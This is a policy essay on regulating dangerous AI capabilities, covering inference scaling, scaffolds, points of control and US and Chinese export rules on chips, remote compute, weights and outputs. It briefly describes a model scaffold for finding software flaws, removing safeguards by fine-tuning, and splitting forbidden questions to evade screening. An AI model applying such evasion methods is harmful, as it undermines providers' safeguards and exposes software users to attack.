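# Regulating AI capabilities that are neither physical goods nor platforms

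## What an AI capability is and where a regulator can act on it

An AI capability is something an AI system can do when someone runs it with given tools, instructions and computing power. Examples include translating a contract and finding a security flaw in a program. Governments want to restrict a few of these capabilities, chiefly those that could help someone break into computer networks or make weapons. They have mostly used existing instruments: export controls, industry pledges, the rules of regulated sectors, and intelligence sharing between companies and the state. Lawmakers wrote the older statutes for physical goods and more recent ones for online platforms that carry users' posts. A capability is neither a physical good nor a platform. Its owner can copy it as a file or rent it out by the query, a rival can learn much of it from its answers, and it can improve after release.

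In *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, published in The Regulatory Review, Kevin Frazier of Texas Law argues that rules should target capabilities and leave most AI alone. In Frazier's view, existing law can handle more convincing deepfakes with modest changes, but help in designing a pathogen lets people without scientific training do something they could not do before. Frazier admits that the line is blurry and that privacy could fall on either side of it. The approach also requires a regulator who can determine what a system can do, and a point at which a rule can be applied.

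### From training to an answer

A developer makes a model by training it. During training, chips perform an enormous number of arithmetic operations on text and other data to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that its predictions improve. After training, the weights are a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, divides the process into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text; post-training, in which the developer shapes its behaviour with feedback; and deployment on a vast number of tasks. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international expert review, attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training. Some providers keep the finished model's weights on their own servers and give users access through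 a chat window or an API, a connection through which a customer's software sends queries over the internet. Others publish the weights, and anyone can then download, run and alter these "open-weight" models.

Running a model also takes computation. The model produces its answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and each token takes a little inference compute, the computing power used to run the model. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more inference compute, and they usually do better when the user allows more steps. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published a chart of scores on a hard mathematics test. Scores rose with both the compute used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and the compute used to answer the questions.

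### Why release day does not fix a capability

A test score therefore depends on how long the tester lets the model work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models, meaning those among the most capable at a given time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a model's capability as a curve that depends on how much compute it uses. AISI's researchers measured cybersecurity tasks by how long they take a skilled human, and estimated the longest tasks a model can complete four times out of five. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the estimate for the leading models was roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens and the same weights, it was 14 hours. A model can use the extra tokens for one long attempt, in which it corrects its own mistakes, or for many short attempts, only one of which has to succeed.

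In a separate AISI experiment with simulated attacks on a corporate network and an industrial control system, increasing the number of tokens from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent. The operator needed no particular technical knowledge to get this gain.

The benefit of extra compute varies a great deal by subject. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let six models use more compute than testers normally allow and compared the results.

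| Test | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
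| HealthBench | clinical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics average is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and its spread across models (11.0 points) is nearly as large as the gain. The low averages on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench have different causes. Testers already allow up to 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, so models may have gained much of the benefit before the comparison begins. On HealthBench, models level off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and does little where feedback is weak.

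Ord offers a rule of thumb for trading one kind of compute against the other, counted in orders of magnitude (powers of ten):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

If a model trained with 10^24 operations used 10,000 times more inference, it would be close to a model trained with 10^27, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. That equivalent is above the training-compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 that European and American rules have used to identify potentially dangerous models, though the model's actual training compute has not changed. Ord cautions that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more inference doesn't help, and that the benefit depends on the task.

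Compute is one of several sources of growth in AI capability. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that leave the base model unchanged. Inference gain comes from using more compute when the model runs. Systems gain comes from what engineers build around the model, called a scaffold, which can include tools, elaborate instructions or teams of copies that work together. Asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer never had, such as a government's classified list of software flaws. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, the first agent built on a language model to discover a previously unknown software flaw, combined a model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger. A new way of using inference compute brought a small Qwen model level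 with OpenAI's larger o3-mini. Goemans and colleagues conclude that testing before release becomes less effective, because a developer cannot try every scaffold that others will later build, and a good method spreads freely once people know it.

Goemans and colleagues also consider the objection that the base model still limits what any scaffold can do. Anthropic has produced some evidence for it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's model Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while the newer Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. Goemans and colleagues reply that additions let more people reach a dangerous level of capability even where they don't raise the maximum. Both can be true. A regulator can learn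 a good deal about a model by testing it before release, but if performance was still climbing when the test stopped, the score is a lower bound.

### One task, from chip to answer

Carlini and colleagues describe one task, the search for unknown flaws in open-source software, from start to finish. An instrument can act on six points of control in this task: chips, weights, access, outputs, use and the developer.

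Using an AI model for a task requires chips, as training the model did. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), compute appeals to regulators because officials can measure it, detect it and deny people access to it, and because its supply chain is concentrated in chip manufacturing.

A model's weights are a file that runs on chips, and a copy works as well as the original. Anyone who steals or lawfully downloads the file therefore escapes every rule that operates through the provider's servers. But Ord points out that a thief must still pay for inference, and that if most of the cost moves there, the bill for running the model at the scale of a leading service could far exceed the cost of training.

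The next stage is access. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers, under a programme named Project Glasswing, so that they could start repairing important software before comparable models became widely available.

The researchers put the program and its source code in a container, a computing environment with no internet connection, and asked the model in one paragraph to find a security flaw. The model read the code, identified a possible flaw, ran the program to test it, and repeated this until it either reported a flaw or concluded that it had found none. A simple scaffold helped direct the search. The model first ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain a flaw, then separate copies examined different files, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.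 A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

The output is what the AI system produces, in this case a report with a demonstration that the flaw is real. A provider can screen outputs, log them, or refuse certain requests, but it cannot recall a report once it has been sent.

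It is harder for a regulator to intervene at the point of use, because an attacker can exploit a software flaw using the same report that a maintainer needs to fix it. Fixes are also slow to arrive. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws across 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them.

Finally, a regulator can act on the developer, which chose what to train, what to test and when to release. A rule on the developer can reach decisions that nobody outside the company sees. But a rule that covered only the capabilities a developer set out to build would miss a lot. For example, Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and the same improvements make the model better at repairing software.

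### What export law and platform law take for granted

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on civilian and dual-use items. Its guide to the Export Administration Regulations, *Steps for Using the EAR*, lists five facts that determine an exporter's duties: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

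U.S. export controls also cover items with no physical form. U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* defines an item as "a commodity, software, or technology". BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include any transmission out of the country, and also the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside it, a "deemed export". The main difficulty is that the five facts presuppose a discrete item that stays as it was when classified, a border for it to cross or a foreign person for it to reach, and an exporter who can find out who receives it and why.

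An official can identify a file of model weights and forbid its transfer, although its capability may grow after it is classified. The file crosses a border if a company sends it abroad, but if a customer abroad queries the model through an API, only text crosses and the weights stay where they are. BIS guidance already ties various duties to what an exporter knows about the end user and the end use. An API provider can look up a customer's account, but a developer who publishes weights has no such record of who receives them. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* also excludes published software from the regulations, with exceptions that include some encryption code.

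Platform law starts from a service that carries other people's content. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, the proposal that became the EU's Digital Services Act, defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at that user's request, and an online platform as a hosting service that also spreads the information to the public. *Who does the DSA apply to?*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, includes social media and app stores among the hosts. Operators of these services get conditional protection from liability. Under the earlier E-Commerce Directive, as *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* explains, they were not liable for illegal content they did not know about.

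A chatbot's reply has no outside author, because the provider's model composes it in answer to the user's question. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* (31 August 2026) reflects this problem, designating Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms but ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, observes that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that converses, and that the platform label would have brought a liability shield. The duties, which include risk assessments and independent audits, attach to the search function, which has 159.1 million users according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. A request to examine a program for flaws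 need not involve that function.

One assumption of platform law that holds for API access is that the operator stays connected to its users, can see what passes through the service and can change the service overnight. An open-weight model that someone runs at home has no such operator for a regulator to approach.

### Five tests for an instrument

These mismatches suggest five questions to put to any instrument, old or new.

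1. What does it act on? The answer is one or more of the six points of control, and it largely settles what the instrument will miss. A limit on chip sales, for example, does nothing about a model that someone already runs on chips they own.

2. What triggers it? The trigger may be an amount of training compute, a test result, a transaction or a harm. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviews the main compute thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. Ord explains why adding one would be awkward: the thresholds aim at "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", and inference depends on use. Test results bring their own trouble. AISI kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens on one set of cyber tests because, without it, models succeeded so often that nobody could calculate how long a task they could handle. A trigger that refers to a capability has to state the budget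 as well.

3. Who must comply? Ansari separates the developer, the deployer who serves the model to others, the end user, and the fine-tuner who trains it further or builds a scaffold around it. One company can be both developer and deployer. With an open-weight model, all four may be strangers to one another.

4. Can anyone detect a breach? Ansari examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules when a model is in use, and finds that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial production. That count holds against a cooperative deployer and users of low to medium capability. None of the twenty is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, and fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside the model. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, likewise notes that misuse of open-weight models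 is harder to prevent and trace.

5. Can a mistake be undone? A provider can close an account or reopen it within minutes, but nobody can recall published weights. Mistakes also run both ways. Access that is too loose may arm an attacker, and access that is too tight may keep a maintainer from finding a flaw first. Of the flaws that Anthropic had disclosed by November 2026, 4,458 still had no patch that the company knew of.

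## Export controls on chips and rented computing power

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to hold back Chinese AI by withholding the chips used to train and run it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the inputs to an AI system as data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms without taking them from their owner, but a chip can only be in one place, so a seller can keep it from a buyer by refusing to ship it. In theory, a developer without enough chips therefore cannot train or run the most capable models.

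Sastry and colleagues see promise in using compute this way, but they list reasons it might fail. Algorithms and hardware improve, so the same result takes fewer chips each year. Some dangerous models are narrow and need little compute. A ban on a valuable product also gives people a reason to evade it. The American controls have run into at least two of these problems, technical improvement and evasion.

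### Four years of chip controls

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first of the current controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment, and extended to chips made abroad with American technology. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives their first aim as cutting China off from the future of AI and high-performance computing.

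In 2022, BIS decided which chips to control by how fast they calculated and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* judges that BIS put too much weight on connection speed. A manufacturer could understate that speed, or sell a chip whose speed the buyer could adjust later. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sold China versions with slower connections. BIS also underestimated how much a buyer could do by connecting many weaker chips, which is inefficient but works. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone whose processor the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process (a smaller number means denser circuits). The controls had been meant to stop Chinese factories at 14 to 16 nanometres.

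BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules that October, dropping connection speed from the chip test and relying mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much calculation a chip can do. In December 2024 BIS added 140 organisations in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to its Entity List, which names parties that need a licence to receive American goods, and told exporters to scrutinise their customers more closely. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, was issued in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled some model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

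None of these rules clearly covered renting computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network. BIS confirmed the opinion in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore use the same chip in someone else's data centre in Malaysia. By January 2026, renting had become the easiest way round the ban on shipments, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology.

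### The rule of November 2026

BIS closed much of this gap with an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public comments on it. The rule has been in force since 19 November 2026, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) bases the new duty on the movement and use of chips, which export law already covers.

A supplier shipping 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a locally owned data centre in Japan needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. The destination alone does not require a licence. Country Group D:5 consists of the countries under a US arms embargo. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips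 abroad* (Johnson, 2026) counts more than 20 of them, including China, Iran and North Korea. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company is considered Chinese for this purpose.

"Knowledge" in export law includes being aware that something is highly likely, so not asking does not protect a supplier. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

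The duty continues after delivery. If the Japanese operator sells its capacity to local firms at first and takes on a large Chinese tenant a year later, it must then get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), another law firm's alert, notes that the duty applies even to a holder who had no part in the original sale. It also applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server, because the rule removes the usual allowance for foreign products with a small American component. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. BIS will decide applications case by case.

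The rule counts the chips in "linked data centers" together to stop an operator from dividing one big installation into several small ones. Data centers are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each rent 400 H100s to Chinese companies together exceed the threshold, while without the link each falls well below it. As worded, the rule would let a Chinese company rent a smaller block of chips from each of several unconnected operators. This arrangement would be poor for training one large model, since the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running many copies of a finished model, which can operate independently.

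BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop or social network shows its users, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat. The exception depends on how chips are used, and the same chips can run a recommender system or train a language model. Enforcers will therefore need a way to tell these workloads apart.

A second licence requirement applies to any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the volume and whoever the customers are. BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt if the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a licence, while its Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The Secretary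 of Commerce can add countries to the list, and BIS has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

The rule also narrows the ways chip designers in restricted countries can have advanced chips made abroad, and it formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its classification for model weights.

The rule doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company renting a chip that has never left Virginia, because the duty arises when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House of Representatives, would give BIS clearer authority over remote access, and IST describes it as covering some foreign use of computing power inside the United States. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), supports the bill but finds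 that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

The regulations calculate a chip's TPP as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and the factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers. Including it stops a manufacturer from lowering a chip's rating by quoting its speed for a different size of number, since a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same rating either way.

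An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already includes the factor of 2 because it counts multiplications and additions separately, so the chip's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Reaching the threshold of 12,000,000 therefore takes roughly 760 H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 reach the threshold.

The Diffusion Rule's exception for small shipments let a single buyer outside the embargoed countries receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. BIS described that as too little compute to present a significant risk.

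If 760 H100s each sustain 40 per cent of their peak speed, which is reasonable for a well-run training job, together they perform about 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. No developer would attempt that, so the rule's threshold is low enough to cover runs of that size.

### How much capability the compute buys

The same number of operations produces more capability each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient annually. At that rate, work that needed 10^26 operations would need about 2.8 × 10^24 two years later (10^26 ÷ 6²). Those same 760 chips could finish it in three and a half months.

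The estimate can also show how long a shortage of chips delays a developer. If two developers use equally good algorithms and one has k times less compute, the poorer one reaches a given capability later by

delay in years = log k ÷ log 6

A developer with a tenth of the compute is delayed by about 1.3 years, and one with a hundredth by about 2.6. By this estimate, chip controls delay a developer, and whether the delay justifies the controls depends on what a government does with the time. Better algorithms also help the developer with more compute, so the one with less can pass a fixed danger level and still be behind.

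The formula probably overestimates the poorer developer, because finding better algorithms takes experiments, and experiments take chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, but he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer can make up for missing chips by adopting methods that others have published, but it will find it harder to get ahead of them.

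According to Kaplan's post, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule triggered only by training compute above 10^26 operations would have missed them. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high. This weakens one of the main reasons for basing rules on compute, which is that outsiders can measure it. An official can count the chips in a building, but may have to ask the developer how many operations it used to train a particular model.

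Training-compute thresholds still have advantages. Developers plan their training compute in advance, so a duty based on compute can begin before a dangerous model exists, whereas one based on test results has to wait until there is a model to test. A threshold also exempts small developers and university laboratories, which Sastry and colleagues regard as an essential safeguard. They recommend that governments periodically review which technologies are controlled, and the obvious revision to a training threshold is to lower it. But keeping up with a sixfold annual gain would mean lowering it 36-fold in two years, and each cut would cover more of the small developers it was meant to exempt. A threshold is more useful as a first step in choosing which developers to examine than as a measure of danger.

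Lowering the training threshold would not cover inference, because the threshold counts only the computation used in training. If a model uses 100 billion weights for each token, producing a token takes roughly 200 billion operations, or two per weight. The 50 million tokens that AISI allowed in its longer cybersecurity tests would then take about 10^19 operations. That is one ten-millionth of 10^26 and far below any plausible training threshold, yet the leading models completed much longer tasks with that budget than with a smaller one.

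Chip controls work better here, since a developer who cannot get a chip cannot use it for training, experiments or inference. BIS says that the November rule concerns both training and running advanced models. But even at a tenth of their peak speed, 760 H100s could make about 650 attempts per day of 50 million tokens each with the model in this example. The threshold seems better suited to stopping someone from training a frontier model than to stopping heavy use of one they already have.

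### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese developers

Some of the better evidence that the controls have had an effect comes from their critics. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, a 2026 paper from Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, argues that the controls will largely fail, but accepts that they appear to limit the computing resources of Chinese companies. IST found that buying Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, helps Chinese firms offset a shortage of compute for training frontier models. Chinese companies' renting of computing power abroad is further evidence. Companies can have ordinary reasons to rent abroad, but one that could buy every chip it wanted at home would have less need of data centres in Malaysia.

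Against this, Chatham House cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong open-weight model at far lower cost than its American competitors. The institute credits better memory management and synthetic data (computer-generated training text) rather than the best chips. The controls did not keep DeepSeek from building a competitive model, but they may still have slowed the company down. Nobody knows what it would have built with more chips. Chatham House also argues that any single point of control will fail in time, and proposes adding compute thresholds, checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud, and limits on what queries users may run.

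The US government has also changed the policy while observers were trying to judge it. In January 2026 BIS (2026) replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, qualifies. The government combined the change with a 25 per cent tariff. One argument for the sales was that they would keep Chinese companies dependent on American designs. IST saw no sign of that, since China was continuing to develop its own chips and could approve imports selectively or require buyers to take domestic chips as well. It also warned that the licence conditions are hard to audit once the chips are in China.

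As a result, a Chinese company may now obtain a licence to own H200s in China, while a data centre in Japan needs a licence to rent 800 of them to the same company. The two rules are compatible, because BIS reviews both kinds of application individually, but they make it hard to tell what the controls are for. IST asks what end state the United States wants and how to measure success, and it finds no settled answer. Whether an H200 sale counts as a success depends on whether the aim is to deny China frontier models or to keep it buying American chips.

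Smuggling makes the record even harder to interpret. Chatham House reports that it is widespread and appears to be growing, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly among the routes. The best-known case is Megaspeed International, a company based in Singapore. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, and that it also supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. Diverting chips would have violated the existing controls, but BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions had not barred renting out computing power. Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule contains contestable claims about whether some earlier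 rental arrangements were lawful.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected the company's premises with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry, which was still open in November 2026. That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a rupture with China. BIS's press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for AI and states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote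 the rule.

Diplomacy may also slow enforcement of the new rule. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after its release, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Congress is considering measures that would depend less on the department's discretion. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that their chips remain in authorised locations, and another proposal would let Congress review licences for sales to China. Location checks would help catch smuggled chips, but they wouldn't show who is using a rented chip, which stays in its authorised location while a customer in Beijing uses it remotely. To detect that use, BIS has to rely on what data-centre operators find out and report about their customers, and Megaspeed itself was in the business of renting out computing power.

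## How export law treats weights, access and outputs

The November 2026 rule applies to chips, which are ordinary exports. An AI capability can also leave a country as a file of weights, through remote access to a model that stays in the country, or as the text of an answer. American export law treats these three routes differently, and the law on all three is unsettled. In October 2026, China proposed controls that make different distinctions.

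### Weights

In January 2025 BIS added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the Commerce Control List, which lists items that may need an export licence. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, which in export law means information for developing, producing or using something. The entry covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for American allies, according to Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025). Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025) describes the aim as stopping transfers to "non-trusted actors" and adds that the control did not apply to open-source models.

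A developer could therefore avoid control under 4E091 by publishing the weights. This makes some sense because a licence requirement cannot keep anyone from a file that is already public, but the reasoning is weaker before publication, when officials could still stop the file from spreading.

Nobody found out how well the entry would have worked, because BIS gave up enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the month companies had to start complying, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* records. But 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster describe this period as unclear, because the Diffusion Rule had also codified older guidance and companies could not tell which parts still applied. The November 2026 rule removed the entry, so developers no longer have a standing rule that specifies in advance which weights need a licence.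 Export law can still apply to unpublished weights in some cases. For example, BIS can require a licence for any item under its regulations if it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will go to the military intelligence services of certain countries.

It is also unclear which legal category weights belong to. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, points out that technology in the statute is always information necessary for some other item, as a blueprint is for an engine. An official who calls a model "technology" should therefore be able to name the item it is needed to develop, produce or use. The regulations do list "models" among the forms technology can take, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and was not written with language models in mind. The Diffusion Rule avoided part of this difficulty by controlling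 weights and leaving open whether a whole model counts as technology.

The classification also matters inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled technology or source code to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen, the law treats this as an export to China. BIS goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, and green-card holders do not count as foreign. The rule excludes object code, the compiled form of a program, which computers can run but people cannot easily read. Weights resemble object code in this respect, but the E in 4E091 marked them as technology. AI developers employ many foreign researchers, so this classification can affect many of their staff. The June 2026 order against Anthropic at first covered its own foreign employees.

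### Access from abroad

BIS addressed remote access in three advisory opinions issued years before large language models existed. An advisory opinion is a letter that applies the regulations to a company's question.

In its 2009 opinion on rented computing capacity, BIS reasoned that the provider does not ship the customer any commodity, software or technology. If the customer uses the rented machines to create controlled data and sends it abroad, the customer is the exporter. In its 2011 opinion, BIS concluded that because the provider is not the exporter of its customers' data, it does not need deemed-export licences for foreign administrators who work on the servers where the data sits. In 2014 BIS applied the same reasoning to software that customers use over the internet without downloading it. According to Mayer Brown's summary, remote use of software is not an export unless technology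 or source code is transferred. Companies have relied widely on the opinions, which were still on BIS's website in mid-2026.

If the opinions apply to AI models, a foreign customer can lawfully obtain most of what the weights would provide through access to the model. For example, a customer abroad can have the model search a program's source code for flaws. However, the customer cannot remove the model's safeguards or keep using it after the provider closes the account. A government that restricts weights but not access therefore keeps some ability to cut off foreign use later.

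In June 2026 the Commerce Department took the opposite view of access when it ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign person use two of its models. Mayer Brown call this reading of the law novel and cite the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked the power to regulate remote access. That inference is somewhat uncertain, because legislators also write bills to settle doubts, and American courts are wary of reading much into a bill that has not passed. BIS's own advisory opinions are better evidence, since they show what the agency thought for more than a decade.

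The bill still needs the Senate's approval. Even if it became law, BIS would have to write rules under it, and those rules could only cover remote access to items that are subject to the regulations. A chip in a data centre clearly is. For a model, officials would first have to decide what the controlled item is. 4E091 settled this for weights, but its repeal reopened the question. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category for items it wants to control before it has worked out a permanent entry, to publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Developers would then know before release whether their models were controlled.

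### Answers as exports

A model's answer can be a controlled export even when access to the model is not. If an engineer in Virginia emails a foreign company the details of a cooling system that lets a turbine blade reach a controlled level of performance, the engineer has exported technology and may need a licence. The same details are still technology if a model in Virginia generates them in reply to the company's question, because the definition of technology does not depend on who wrote them.

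Most answers fall well outside this. Textbooks explain how turbines work in general, and published information is exempt. The regulations also cover only information "required" for a controlled item, meaning the part that is peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. A model that produces a plausible but useless design has arguably released no such information, though it may take an expert to tell that the design is useless. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that when a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent for espionage in 2025, the operators had to check the model's work by hand because it often invented results.

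Software flaws are harder to classify. The control list has an entry for technology used to develop intrusion software, which defeats a computer's protections, but it exempts cyber incident response and vulnerability disclosure, which means telling the people responsible for fixing a flaw about it. A report from a model like Mythos Preview, with a working demonstration of the attack, could therefore be exempt if it goes to a maintainer in Norway but controlled if it goes to someone else there. The provider sees only an account and a question, so it cannot easily tell whether the user is the maintainer.

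An export licence suits a single transfer of an item that already exists when the exporter applies, between parties who can identify themselves. An AI service's answer doesn't exist until a customer asks for it, and the same question can produce a different answer the next time. A customer can also split a forbidden question into several permitted ones and combine the answers. Even if screening made only one mistake in every 100,000 questions, a service that handled 500 million questions a day would make 5,000 mistakes a day. Each could be an unlicensed export or a refusal to help someone with a lawful purpose.

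A provider could manage this risk with filters, account checks and logs, and a regulator could judge whether those safeguards are good enough. But existing export law mostly requires a licence for each transfer, rather than adequate safeguards. The June order took the form of a licence requirement, although its target may have been outputs. Mayer Brown set out a narrower reading, in which BIS was trying to address what the models could produce for an attacker and was not claiming authority over AI models in general.

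### China's Announcement No. 48

China has controlled exports of technology through a single catalogue since 2001. Companies may not export technologies in the prohibited part and need a licence to export those in the restricted part. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]*, a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, includes a revision that added battery manufacturing. On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposes to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI.

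The list is still a draft. Comments closed on 15 November 2026, and the licence requirements and prohibitions will not take effect until the ministries adopt a final version. But a duty to register has applied since the day of the announcement, including to exports already under way. Before exporting a listed technology, a company must tell the ministry who will receive it, where, for what purpose and at roughly what price. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad or licenses it for use abroad, and when the technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

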